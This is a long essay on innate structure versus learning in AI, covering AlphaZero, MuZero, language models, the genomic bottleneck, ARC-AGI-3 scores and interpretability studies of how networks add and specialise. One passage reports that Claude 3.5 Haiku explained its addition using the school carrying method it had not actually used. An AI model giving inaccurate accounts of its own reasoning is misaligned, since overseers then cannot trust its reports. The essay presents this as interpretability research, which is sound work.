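In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) challenges the idea that DeepMind's game programs learned from a blank slate. He treats a mind's abilities as the product of its innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaZero was built with a tree search, a board-shaped representation and the rules of the game. It also used convolution, a network design that lets a program recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. Engineers based this design partly on the visual cortex. Marcus adds that in some ways the program had more specific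 innate knowledge than a person, since people aren't born knowing the rules of Go.

DeepMind's earlier Atari system had less built in. It got the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves, but no rules and no tree search. Marcus suspected it would have failed at Go, and expected DeepMind to need a broader set of innate machinery to handle both kinds of game.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to predict the consequences of moves without being given the rules of the game. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a set of numbers, a second predicts how a move would change those numbers, and a third uses them to predict good moves and the eventual result. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as they lead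 to good predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and beat the previous best Atari program in 42 of 57 games.

Marcus was wrong about needing a broader set of built-in knowledge, but he had a point about the search. MuZero kept the search, and a version trained without it on the game Ms. Pac-Man learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

Marcus and Sutton disagree less about AlphaZero than they seem to. Tree search is one of the two general methods Sutton wants designers to build in, and he also accepts convolution. They differ over what else should be built into a general intelligence. Marcus proposed ten candidates, including representations of objects, causality, and the difference between a kind of thing and a particular example of it. In a 2017 debate with Marcus, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that none of the ten had to be innate.

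Sutton's evidence only partly supports LeCun, because success in one field doesn't show that the same minimal structure will work in every field. But designers have since removed some of the structure Marcus thought important. In 2020, for example, researchers at Google found that a network without convolution could classify photographs as well as the best convolutional networks, provided it had enough training images. Convolution can therefore reduce the training data a network needs, even though it isn't necessary for this task.

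### What goes into a language model

Language models need different ingredients from AlphaZero, as the table shows.

| | AlphaZero | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Network matched to the board | Transformer, a network that uses attention and can also process images or sound |
| Objective | Predict the winner and the moves the search prefers | Predict the next piece of text, then do well on tasks and feedback |
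| Rules and search | Complete rules of the game and a tree search | No rules of grammar, and usually no built-in tree search |
| Data | Its own games | Trillions of words, mostly by people, plus sample answers and ratings |
| What training produced | Judgement of positions and moves | Grammar, facts, translation, programming and the ability to learn from examples in a prompt |

During the first stage, pretraining, the model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 2 bits if p is 1/4 and 1 bit if p is 1/2. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error.

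Predicting text well can require many other skills. A model that has to continue "17 × 24 =" will do best if it can multiply, and following the argument of a proof helps it predict the next line. Developers then train the model further on sample answers, people's ratings, and problems whose answers a computer can check.

A language model starts "from scratch" in that its weights begin as random numbers and its designers supply no dictionary or theory of objects. But its training data come from people. People who describe a cup falling off a table have used their eyes, memory and sense of cause and effect, decided that the event was worth writing about, and left out most of what doesn't matter. A model trained on their description benefits from all of this without having any of the brain systems that made it possible.

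A language model has less knowledge of its task built into its design than AlphaZero had, but its training data contains much of the knowledge it needs, whereas AlphaZero's contained none. In Marcus's terms, the language model's innate parts are small and its experience is huge, but much of that experience consists of conclusions people had already reached. Its success therefore doesn't show that a simple learner could reach general intelligence from raw experience, and nobody has yet built a comparably general system without data that people made.

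### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, compared AI training with evolution in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes. Karpathy argued that it can't have learned this from rewards, so evolution must have built most of the skill in. He said engineers don't know how to repeat that process but can train models to imitate what people have put on the internet, so they are building something more like ghosts than animals. He called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model a lot of knowledge and ability to start from.

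Patel objected that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so evolution must mainly supply a way of learning, whereas pretraining fills a model with facts. Karpathy replied that pretraining stores knowledge and, separately, creates the general machinery that lets a model pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. He suspected the knowledge might even hinder the model, and he wanted researchers to find a "cognitive core" that keeps the problem-solving ability and drops many of the facts.

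The numbers support Patel's point that the two starting points differ. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The version with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, holds about 1.1 trillion bits, or some 190 times the 6 billion bits in a human genome. Evolution also worked very differently from training on text. A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 250,000 years to read the training tokens, which come to roughly 11 trillion words. A child needs far less language, presumably because evolution has already supplied some useful assumptions.

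But the model can't simply memorise what it reads either. Patel calculates that it has only about 0.07 bits of storage per token, so it has to keep patterns that apply to many texts and lose most of the rest. The human genome has to compress what it passes on much more severely.

### The genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) starts from much the same calculation that Cannell used to argue against an inherited list of connections. Zador rounds the number of neurons up to 100 billion, so the full list would take about 3.7 quadrillion bits. The table compares this with the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons allow 302², or about 91,000, possible connections, with one bit each to record whether they exist.

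| | Roundworm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the genome | 200 million bits | 6 billion bits |
| Bits needed to list the connections | About 91,000 | About 3.7 quadrillion |
| Result | Genome about 2,200 times larger than the list | Genome about 600,000 times smaller than the list |

(Zador gives the human shortfall as at least a factor of a million, which is slightly too high on his own figures.)

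A worm could inherit a complete wiring diagram, but a person has to inherit rules for growing one. A short rule can specify a large network, just as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

Cannell used the numbers to argue that people learn most of what they can do. Zador draws nearly the opposite conclusion about animals. A spider can hunt as soon as it is born and a colt can walk within hours, so their genomes must contain rules that produce useful circuits before any learning. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. In Zador's view, animals depend on an outer loop of evolution and an inner loop of learning, while engineers rely on a network's training to do the work of both. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for this training as "supervised learning".

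He also thinks the bottleneck may be useful, because a genome that can't specify every connection has to encode general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. As evidence, he notes that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long as ours, so the human genome could have grown. This is weak evidence, because most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences that add little information.

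His group later tested the idea in artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They gave each unit in a network a label of 0s and 1s, rather like the molecules that mark a neuron's surface. A much smaller network, the "genome", took the labels of two units as input and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a while, fitted the small one to its connections, rebuilt the large one from it, and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well the rebuilt network did before any further training. Random guessing would score 10 percent on both tasks in the table.

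| Task | Compression | Score "at birth" | Score after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten classes | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A small set of wiring rules can evidently encode a lot of skill. It is less clear whether the bottleneck makes a network better at learning new things. A network whose initial wiring came from a genome learned from digits was slightly slower at learning to recognise clothes than one that started with random wiring. The genome learned from colour photographs did better. When it supplied only the first layer of a network learning to read house numbers, the network reached 50 percent accuracy in 3.2 rounds of training, compared with 4.8 when the researchers copied that layer directly.

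In tests with a simulated running animal, networks trained without a genome often earned the reward for speed in odd ways, such as making the animal tumble along on its head or slide on its back. Networks with compressed wiring made it run normally, and they adapted faster than uncompressed networks to 50 percent stronger gravity.

These experiments differ greatly from biology. The compression in the table is far below the 600,000-fold gap for a human brain, although a genome only has to produce a newborn's brain, not a trained adult's. What each large network learned also went back into its genome, which doesn't happen in animals. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they chose the method for speed.

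Zador concluded from the bottleneck that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. In 2019 he supported this by noting that artificial networks couldn't compete with a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language is no longer a good example, and language models gained their ability without cortical wiring rules. His other examples, such as stalking prey and loading a dishwasher, need a body, so progress with text is much weaker evidence about them.

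### How two older predictions turned out

In his 2002 paper on levels of organisation, Yudkowsky expected human designers to plan an AI's subsystems, including its senses and the machinery for forming concepts. He suggested that a mind with a sense designed for computer code could outperform human programmers with relatively little general intelligence. Language models now write a great deal of code, but nobody designed such a sense for them, and whatever they use instead came from training on programs.

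His warning about leaving things out is harder to judge. Language models can reason in words without parts designed for sight or touch. But the people who wrote their training text had those senses, so the models may depend on them indirectly. The warning would be more convincing if models turned out to be weakest on things people sense but seldom write down.

In 2008, Yudkowsky also debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias about how many ideas AGI would require. Hanson expected progress to come from many small tools and a large stock of knowledge, spread across many firms. He had some sympathy for Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights about architecture might be enough, and that a single project could get far ahead of everyone else.

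In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, as evidence for his side of a debate with Hanson, because a simple design had overtaken years of specialised work on Go. Hanson replied that one powerful tool for board games is weak evidence of how many tools a general mind would need.

Language models are better evidence because they cover so many tasks. One architecture and a few training methods now handle translation, programming and mathematics, which researchers used to treat as separate problems. That favours Yudkowsky's view that intelligence needs few parts, although thousands of smaller engineering improvements also contributed. Hanson was closer to right about content, since the models need an enormous amount of human knowledge, even if they learn it from text instead of from facts entered by hand. He has also been right so far that several firms would keep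 pace with one another. The 2008 debate largely missed the possibility that one system might learn most of the small tools by itself.

### What current models can and can't do

Some of the best recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

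(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more.

People solved all 135 games in ARC-AGI-3. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent. By September, OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Taking more actions than the human used for comparison lowers a model's score, so a model could finish every level and still score about 62.7 percent if it needed 26 percent more actions.

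Astra worked out the games' mechanics, wrote them down as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that scored 30.2 percent in July, similarly translated puzzles into algebra. Marcus listed "structured, algebraic representations" among the things an AI might need to have built in, but here training seems to have produced something like them. However, human texts are full of algebra and logic, so the models may have picked up the notation from people who could already think that way.

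Part of the improvement may also come from practice with similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. OpenAI had even more time to prepare for ARC-AGI-3, so the same doubt applies to Astra.

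Models can also contribute to research when a problem is clearly defined. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines.

Open-ended research is harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two good but unpublished research papers. An agent is a model that can take a series of actions by itself, such as writing and running programs. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the judges rejected both papers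 the agents wrote.

Two cases can't establish a general limit, and the agents predate Astra. Still, the result fits the plausible idea that models are better at solving a problem than at choosing which problem to solve or noticing that an approach is leading nowhere. An ARC-AGI-3 game has hidden rules, but its goal was designed to be discoverable, while research often has no such goal. Long projects also expose the models' weakness at retaining what they learn.

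### Do tools and memory bring the many parts back?

Most people now use a language model through a program called a harness, which passes it information and carries out its actions. The harness may give the model a web browser, a place to run code, or files for notes. Such a system has several specialised parts that depend on one another, which sounds a little like the brain Yudkowsky described.

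On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness greatly affects scores. Astra scored 62.7 percent in ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. It scored 99.9 percent in a second harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between actions and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse its previous work. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score in the standard harness with maximum reasoning, so better access to its past work helped more than extra reasoning did.

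Earlier results also suggest that memory matters. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in an official test that discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3 percent in OpenAI's own test with both memory features switched on. The tests probably differed in other ways too, because OpenAI speaks of tripling its score and 38.3 is almost five times 7.8. Even a threefold gain from memory is large, though. A model that loses its reasoning after every action is in much the same position as the amnesic patient H.M.

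This is good evidence that a general intelligence needs some way to carry its work forward, but not that it needs the particular brain systems people use to do so. Retained reasoning and condensed histories are general methods that engineers can add to a finished model. Because the parts mostly communicate in text, a shared format that the model can already read, the designer doesn't need the thousands of separate translators that Tooby's theory might require.

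Parts made for one task have done much worse. When researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness in March, it scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness suited and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. Sutton's lesson applies almost exactly here, because the human knowledge in the harness helped with one game and was useless for the other. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, similarly accepts general settings that are available to every user but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

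Some of these additions may also become part of the model itself. Users first prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step, and developers later trained models to do it without being asked. The same could happen with memory, which would leave fewer separate parts.

Engineers can find out which parts of an AI system matter by switching them off, which is much harder to do with a brain. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a competition entry that added a lot of machinery to an open model from OpenAI, but had its top-scoring run with all of that machinery turned off.

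## What forms inside trained networks

Engineers choose a network's layers and training data, but a procedure called gradient descent sets its weights in many small steps, without a plan. Natural selection built brains in a broadly similar way. If building without a plan makes brains messy, trained networks should be messy too, and they are much easier to examine than brains.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

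Suppose a tiny network has two weights, u and v, and its output is u × v. The output should be 6, but the weights are 1 and 2, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error for each weight, which is −16 for u and −8 for v. Raising either weight slightly would reduce the error, and raising u would reduce it twice as much. If each weight rises by 0.05 times the size of its slope, u becomes 1.8 and v becomes 2.4, which brings the output to 4.32 and the squared error down to about 2.8. Training a large network repeats this process with billions of weights, usually on a fresh batch of examples at each step.

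Like natural selection, training makes small changes to whatever already exists and can't look ahead. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a simple training algorithm designed by people produces complex mechanisms, much as evolution's simple principles produce intricate organisms.

Mutations arise whether or not they would help, while gradient descent calculates which way to move every weight to reduce the network's error. In a network with a million weights, a small random change typically has only about a thousandth of the effect of an equally large step in the best direction, and half the time it increases the error. Gradient descent is also much faster. A training run of 40,000 steps can finish in hours on a small network, while 40,000 human generations take about a million years.

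Every ancestor of a living animal had to grow up and reproduce, but a network starts with random weights and can be useless for most of its training. Gradient descent still needs a path of small improvements, though. It could change both the signal molecule and the receptor from the earlier example in one step, but if every small change to the old pair made things worse, it would get stuck at that local optimum too. In practice, large networks seem to get stuck less often than one might fear, probably because they have so many weights that some small change usually still helps.

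### Adding on a clock

Arithmetic is a good place to look for hacks, because we know what a correct method looks like. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 whenever the sum reached 113. A clock does this with 12, so 4 hours after 9 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

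The network turned out to treat each number as an angle on a circle. To add two angles, it used these identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers being added, and w is the angle each unit covers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, w can be 30 degrees. Then 9 becomes 270 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1, and 4 becomes 120 degrees, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of 0.87. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.5) − (−1) × 0.87 = 0.87, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5. Those are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

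The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1. On the clock, 2 o'clock scores 0.87 and 7 o'clock scores −1. With 113 positions instead of 12, the next number up would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. The network avoids this by adding five such scores with larger values of w, so that each unit is between 14/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. If the five scores are weighted equally, the right answer gets 5 and the next number up gets about −2.

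Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depended on the pattern in its weights, since the pattern could have been a coincidence. Removing any one of the five waves from the network's output raised its error significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered the error by 70 percent. When they blocked the ten directions in the network's activity that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than random guessing.

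The researchers trained the network on only 30 percent of the possible pairs, and for the first 1,400 passes through them it memorised the answers. The circular method formed gradually over the next 8,000 passes, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. The network then dropped its memorised answers, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

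Weight decay, which steadily pushes weights to be smaller, led the network to drop its memorised answers, because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorising does. The last term in AlphaZero's training formula works in much the same way. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never switched to the circular method. This looks a little like evolution after a gene duplicates, since the old method kept working while the new one formed. Useless parts use up an animal's energy, but a network may keep them unless its training penalises them.

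A person would just add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary, but trigonometry suits a network because the identities require only multiplying and adding, which is how a network works. The method is also accurate and compact, so it would be hard to call it a hack. Other networks have learned it too, including an image generator that learned to add pictures of numbers, described in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026). However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn a method that doesn't use the identities.

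### How language models add

Nanda's network only did addition, whereas a language model has to learn arithmetic along with everything else. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a much less tidy method in four language models. Its main example is "226 − 68 =", which a model has to answer without writing out any steps.

In Llama 3 8B, the model Nikankin and colleagues studied most closely, many of the neurons important for arithmetic follow a partial rule. One neuron becomes active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range slightly more likely to be the output. Suppose a second rule favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also satisfies the third. No single rule performs the subtraction,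 but the combination identifies the right answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

To find the parts that matter, the researchers ran the model on one problem and replaced the activity of a single part with that part's activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the part matters, the model becomes less likely to give the first problem's answer, 158, and more likely to give the second's, 38. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of the layer's contribution to the answer. The researchers matched 91 percent of these neurons to some simple rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because the remaining rules still made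 the right answer more likely.

Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of another model, Pythia, from different stages of training. The finished model's rules had built up gradually from an early stage, while some other rules had lost their importance and become, in the researchers' word, "vestigial". The researchers suspect that models settle on simple strategies early and then keep reinforcing them, which would be path dependence without inheritance from ancestors.

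But some of the untidiness may lie in the description, because people chose the categories of rule. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark describe something neater. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and propose that the models add by a version of the clock method. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. Responses to even numbers repeat every 2 steps, and responses to numbers ending in 8 repeat every 10, so neurons with either pattern could be responding to a position on a circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such repeating patterns play a part, but think many other rules do too.

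Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, does addition. To add 36 and 59, the model uses parallel pathways, including one that approximates the sum and another that uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the answer ends in 5. Their combined results give 95. This process is more orderly than the figure of 200 neurons per layer suggests, but it differs from the method taught in schools.

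The Anthropic team works with a substitute model, in which about 30 million "features" replace some of the original neurons and are easier to interpret. They use it to diagram how features influence one another, then test the diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. In the clearest demonstration, the team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it activated features for Texas and answered Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. But the model also had a shortcut that led towards Austin without going through Texas, so it was using a proper method and a cruder one at the same time.

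The language models' way of adding is probably a hack. The case is stronger than for most of the brain systems discussed so far, because a better alternative exists. Nanda's transformer, with one layer and 512 neurons in its main processing stage, adds almost perfectly within its range, and a language model has room for many circuits of that size. However, a language model's training rewards good predictions across all kinds of text, and exact sums are a tiny part of that. The designers' choice of tokens is also partly to blame. Llama 3 takes in any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input lacks the separate digits that the school method needs. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) describes a small transformer that was trained on digits and did learn to process each digit position separately.

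### Specialists nobody designed

Training can also produce separate parts for different tasks within a network. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained a network to recognise both faces and objects. The network used the same early layers for both tasks but processed them separately in later layers. Disabling the units most important for one task impaired that task much more than the other. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, who had spent decades studying the brain's face area, concluded that the brain has a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like".

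That goes a little too far, since the experiment compared two tasks in one type of network. The experiment does show that a face area needn't be an inherited module or an accident of history. The network also partly separated food from other objects, at a time when no food area was known in the brain. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then reported two regions that respond to food, in brain scans of eight people. However, *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* argues that such regions respond to food as one kind of object that people pick up, which would make them weaker confirmation of the network result.

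A unit's selective responses alone are poor evidence of specialisation. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes untrained networks with random weights in which some units responded selectively to faces. Researchers have to disable such units to find out whether a network uses them.

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues tried this with language in 2025. They used a method from brain scanning to find the units in language models that respond most selectively to language. Removing those units impaired the models' performance on language tasks. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle object that removing a unit by setting it to zero can do harm unrelated to its normal function. The removed units may have been unusually active units that the models needed for all tasks.

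Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) partly answered this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave six models 46 tasks of four kinds, and each kind depends on a different brain network in people. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as "the key is" and "the keys are". For each task, the researchers found the 0.1 percent of neurons that mattered most, set those neurons to the activity they would have had for the other version, and measured the effect on every other task.

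| Neurons disrupted | Drop in accuracy on tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disrupting the models' language neurons caused grammatical mistakes, but the models still mostly reasoned correctly. Disrupting their neurons for physical reasoning produced well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

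One theory is that brains specialise because using only a few neurons for each task saves energy. Nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons, so saving energy can't be why language models specialise. Han and colleagues suggest instead that separate neurons stop different kinds of processing from interfering with one another, and stop new learning from overwriting old. Their explanation is plausible, given how readily networks forget, but they didn't test it.

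The specialists are also less distinct than the word "modular" suggests. Two tasks of the same kind shared only 12.9 percent of their most important neurons on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks of different kinds. Results can depend on the method too. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but removing the English neurons reliably hurt English more than Chinese in only five. The pattern also changed depending on how a neuron's importance was measured.

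The results also depend on how many units researchers remove. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 0.5 percent of units most involved in grammatical agreement had an average effect of 5.3 percent on a grammar test, compared with 1.0 percent for random units. When 5 percent of units were removed, the figures were 15.2 and 12.7 percent, so most of the damage was no longer specific to the units involved in agreement.

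### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

A network can divide its work sensibly and still do each part in a muddled way. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues propose that networks trained by gradient descent tend to have "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores what should be one piece of knowledge as several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. They question the common belief that a network's representations improve as it gets bigger.

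Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked favourites from a set of images, and the site produced slightly altered versions of them. A small network drew each image by calculating the colour at every point. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took the skull's network and used gradient descent to train a second one to draw the same picture.

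The two networks draw almost identical skulls in very different ways. In the bred network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, changing another makes an eye wink, and a single set of calculations produces both sides of the skull. In the trained network, similar changes mostly distort the picture, because the network built the two sides separately without using their symmetry.

Here a form of selection produced a tidier design than gradient descent did. But Picbreeder's visitors kept whatever looked interesting rather than trying to draw a skull. A picture that varies in sensible ways has more interesting offspring, so over many generations their choices would favour networks that are easy to modify. The trained network had a fixed target, and nothing in its training favoured being easy to modify. The bred networks also started small and grew. Because all these things differed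 at once, the comparison can't show that gradient descent itself caused the messier design.

These networks are very different from large language models. A network that draws one picture has room to store the same thing twice, while a language model has so little storage per word of training text that it has to reuse patterns. Nanda's network also shows that gradient descent can replace a fragmented solution with a unified one, at least when large weights are penalized. Han's language neurons were barely entangled with reasoning.

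But some findings in language models look a lot like fracture. Addition and subtraction are closely related, yet Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45 percent of the neurons important to each arithmetic operation were unique to it. The small overlap between tasks of the same kind in Han's study might have a similar explanation. I don't think either result is conclusive, since two operations can reasonably need some different parts.

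Higher test scores can't answer the question either. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis mathematically and points out that two networks can give the same answers on ordinary data but respond differently when someone intervenes on them, as the two skull networks do. The best test would be to repeat the Picbreeder comparison in a language model, but nobody has bred a language model.

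### Ability, reliability and understanding

A network can clearly have impressive abilities despite untidy internal workings. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues suggested that better mathematics might require fundamental changes to how developers build and train models. Models have since become far better at mathematics, but largely by writing out their reasoning and using tools such as a calculator, much as people use pencil and paper. These methods compensate for weak mental arithmetic but don't necessarily improve it.

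Reliability suffers more, because the failures of a bag of rules are harder to predict than those of an ordinary program. A program that never carries will fail on every sum that needs a carry, so a tester can find the fault and predict which sums it will affect. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 got right with 50 it got wrong. Slightly more neurons with relevant rules applied to the wrong ones, though the researchers had expected too few rules to apply, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support in total. Nobody could have guessed that from the problems themselves. By contrast, once Quirke and Barez had worked out how their small network added, they could identify and explain a rare type of sum on which it did badly.

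Researchers need to look inside a model to learn how it reached an answer, because its own explanation can be wrong. When the Anthropic team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. It had presumably learned that explanation from human text, separately from learning to add. People also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking, but researchers can rerun a model's computation with one feature swapped, which neuroscientists can't do with a human thought.

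Even with that advantage, Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful cases capture a small fraction of what the model does. This limited understanding makes models risky to repair. If knowledge is fractured, a developer who corrects one copy of a mistake may leave others in place, and if it is entangled, the correction may change an unrelated behaviour that nobody tested.

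## Does the brain's complexity make AGI hard to build?

Engineers have trained language models that do much of what people do, but they understand only a small part of how those models work. Many people used to assume that engineers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Since nobody understands the brain well, and a brain that evolved without a plan may be especially hard to understand, they concluded that AGI was a long way off.

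### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, published "The Singularity Isn't Near" with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They were responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass all human abilities by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the pair argued that human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast computers. Engineers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

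Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake, the idea that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example of the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

The brake could offset even very fast progress. Suppose each new level of detail takes twice as much work to understand as the one before, and the amount of work neuroscientists can do doubles every decade. They would still understand only one more level per decade, so Kurzweil's exponential growth in tools would produce only steady progress in knowledge.

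AI Impacts objects that Allen offers no measurements of how fast brain science or AI is advancing, or how far either has to go. Without them, nobody can tell whether progress will be too slow to produce AGI by a particular date. The more serious weakness is the premise, quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, that nobody can create the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Language models have undermined this premise, because their developers had to understand training but didn't need a theory of grammar or reasoning to build a model that could write and reason. Allen and Greaves had considered building AI from scratch, but they expected the same brake to slow that research too.

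Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), arguing that mathematics can't describe the brain accurately enough for a computer to reproduce what it does. Their reason is that the brain is a complex system in the technical sense that it constantly takes in energy, its parts change how they affect one another, and its past behaviour doesn't reveal everything it might do later. They argue that more data wouldn't help, because past examples may not represent the situations the brain will face next.

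This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will predict exactly what a particular person will do next year. But an AGI doesn't have to match any particular person the way a weather forecast has to match the weather. Two accountants can both do a company's books correctly even though neither could predict the other's thoughts. Landgrebe and Smith also expected that machines would never master human conversation. They could still say that language models haven't, but the models have got much further than one would expect if past examples were such a poor guide.

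### Are brains programmable?

In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* from his 2026 book, the theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette rejects the idea that evolution programmed the brain like a computer. He explains that programming means writing instructions to reach a goal, while evolution has no goal and writes no instructions. It selects among random changes, most of them unspecific. A mutation might make the whole brain bigger or fold it differently, but it won't add a connection between two particular neurons.

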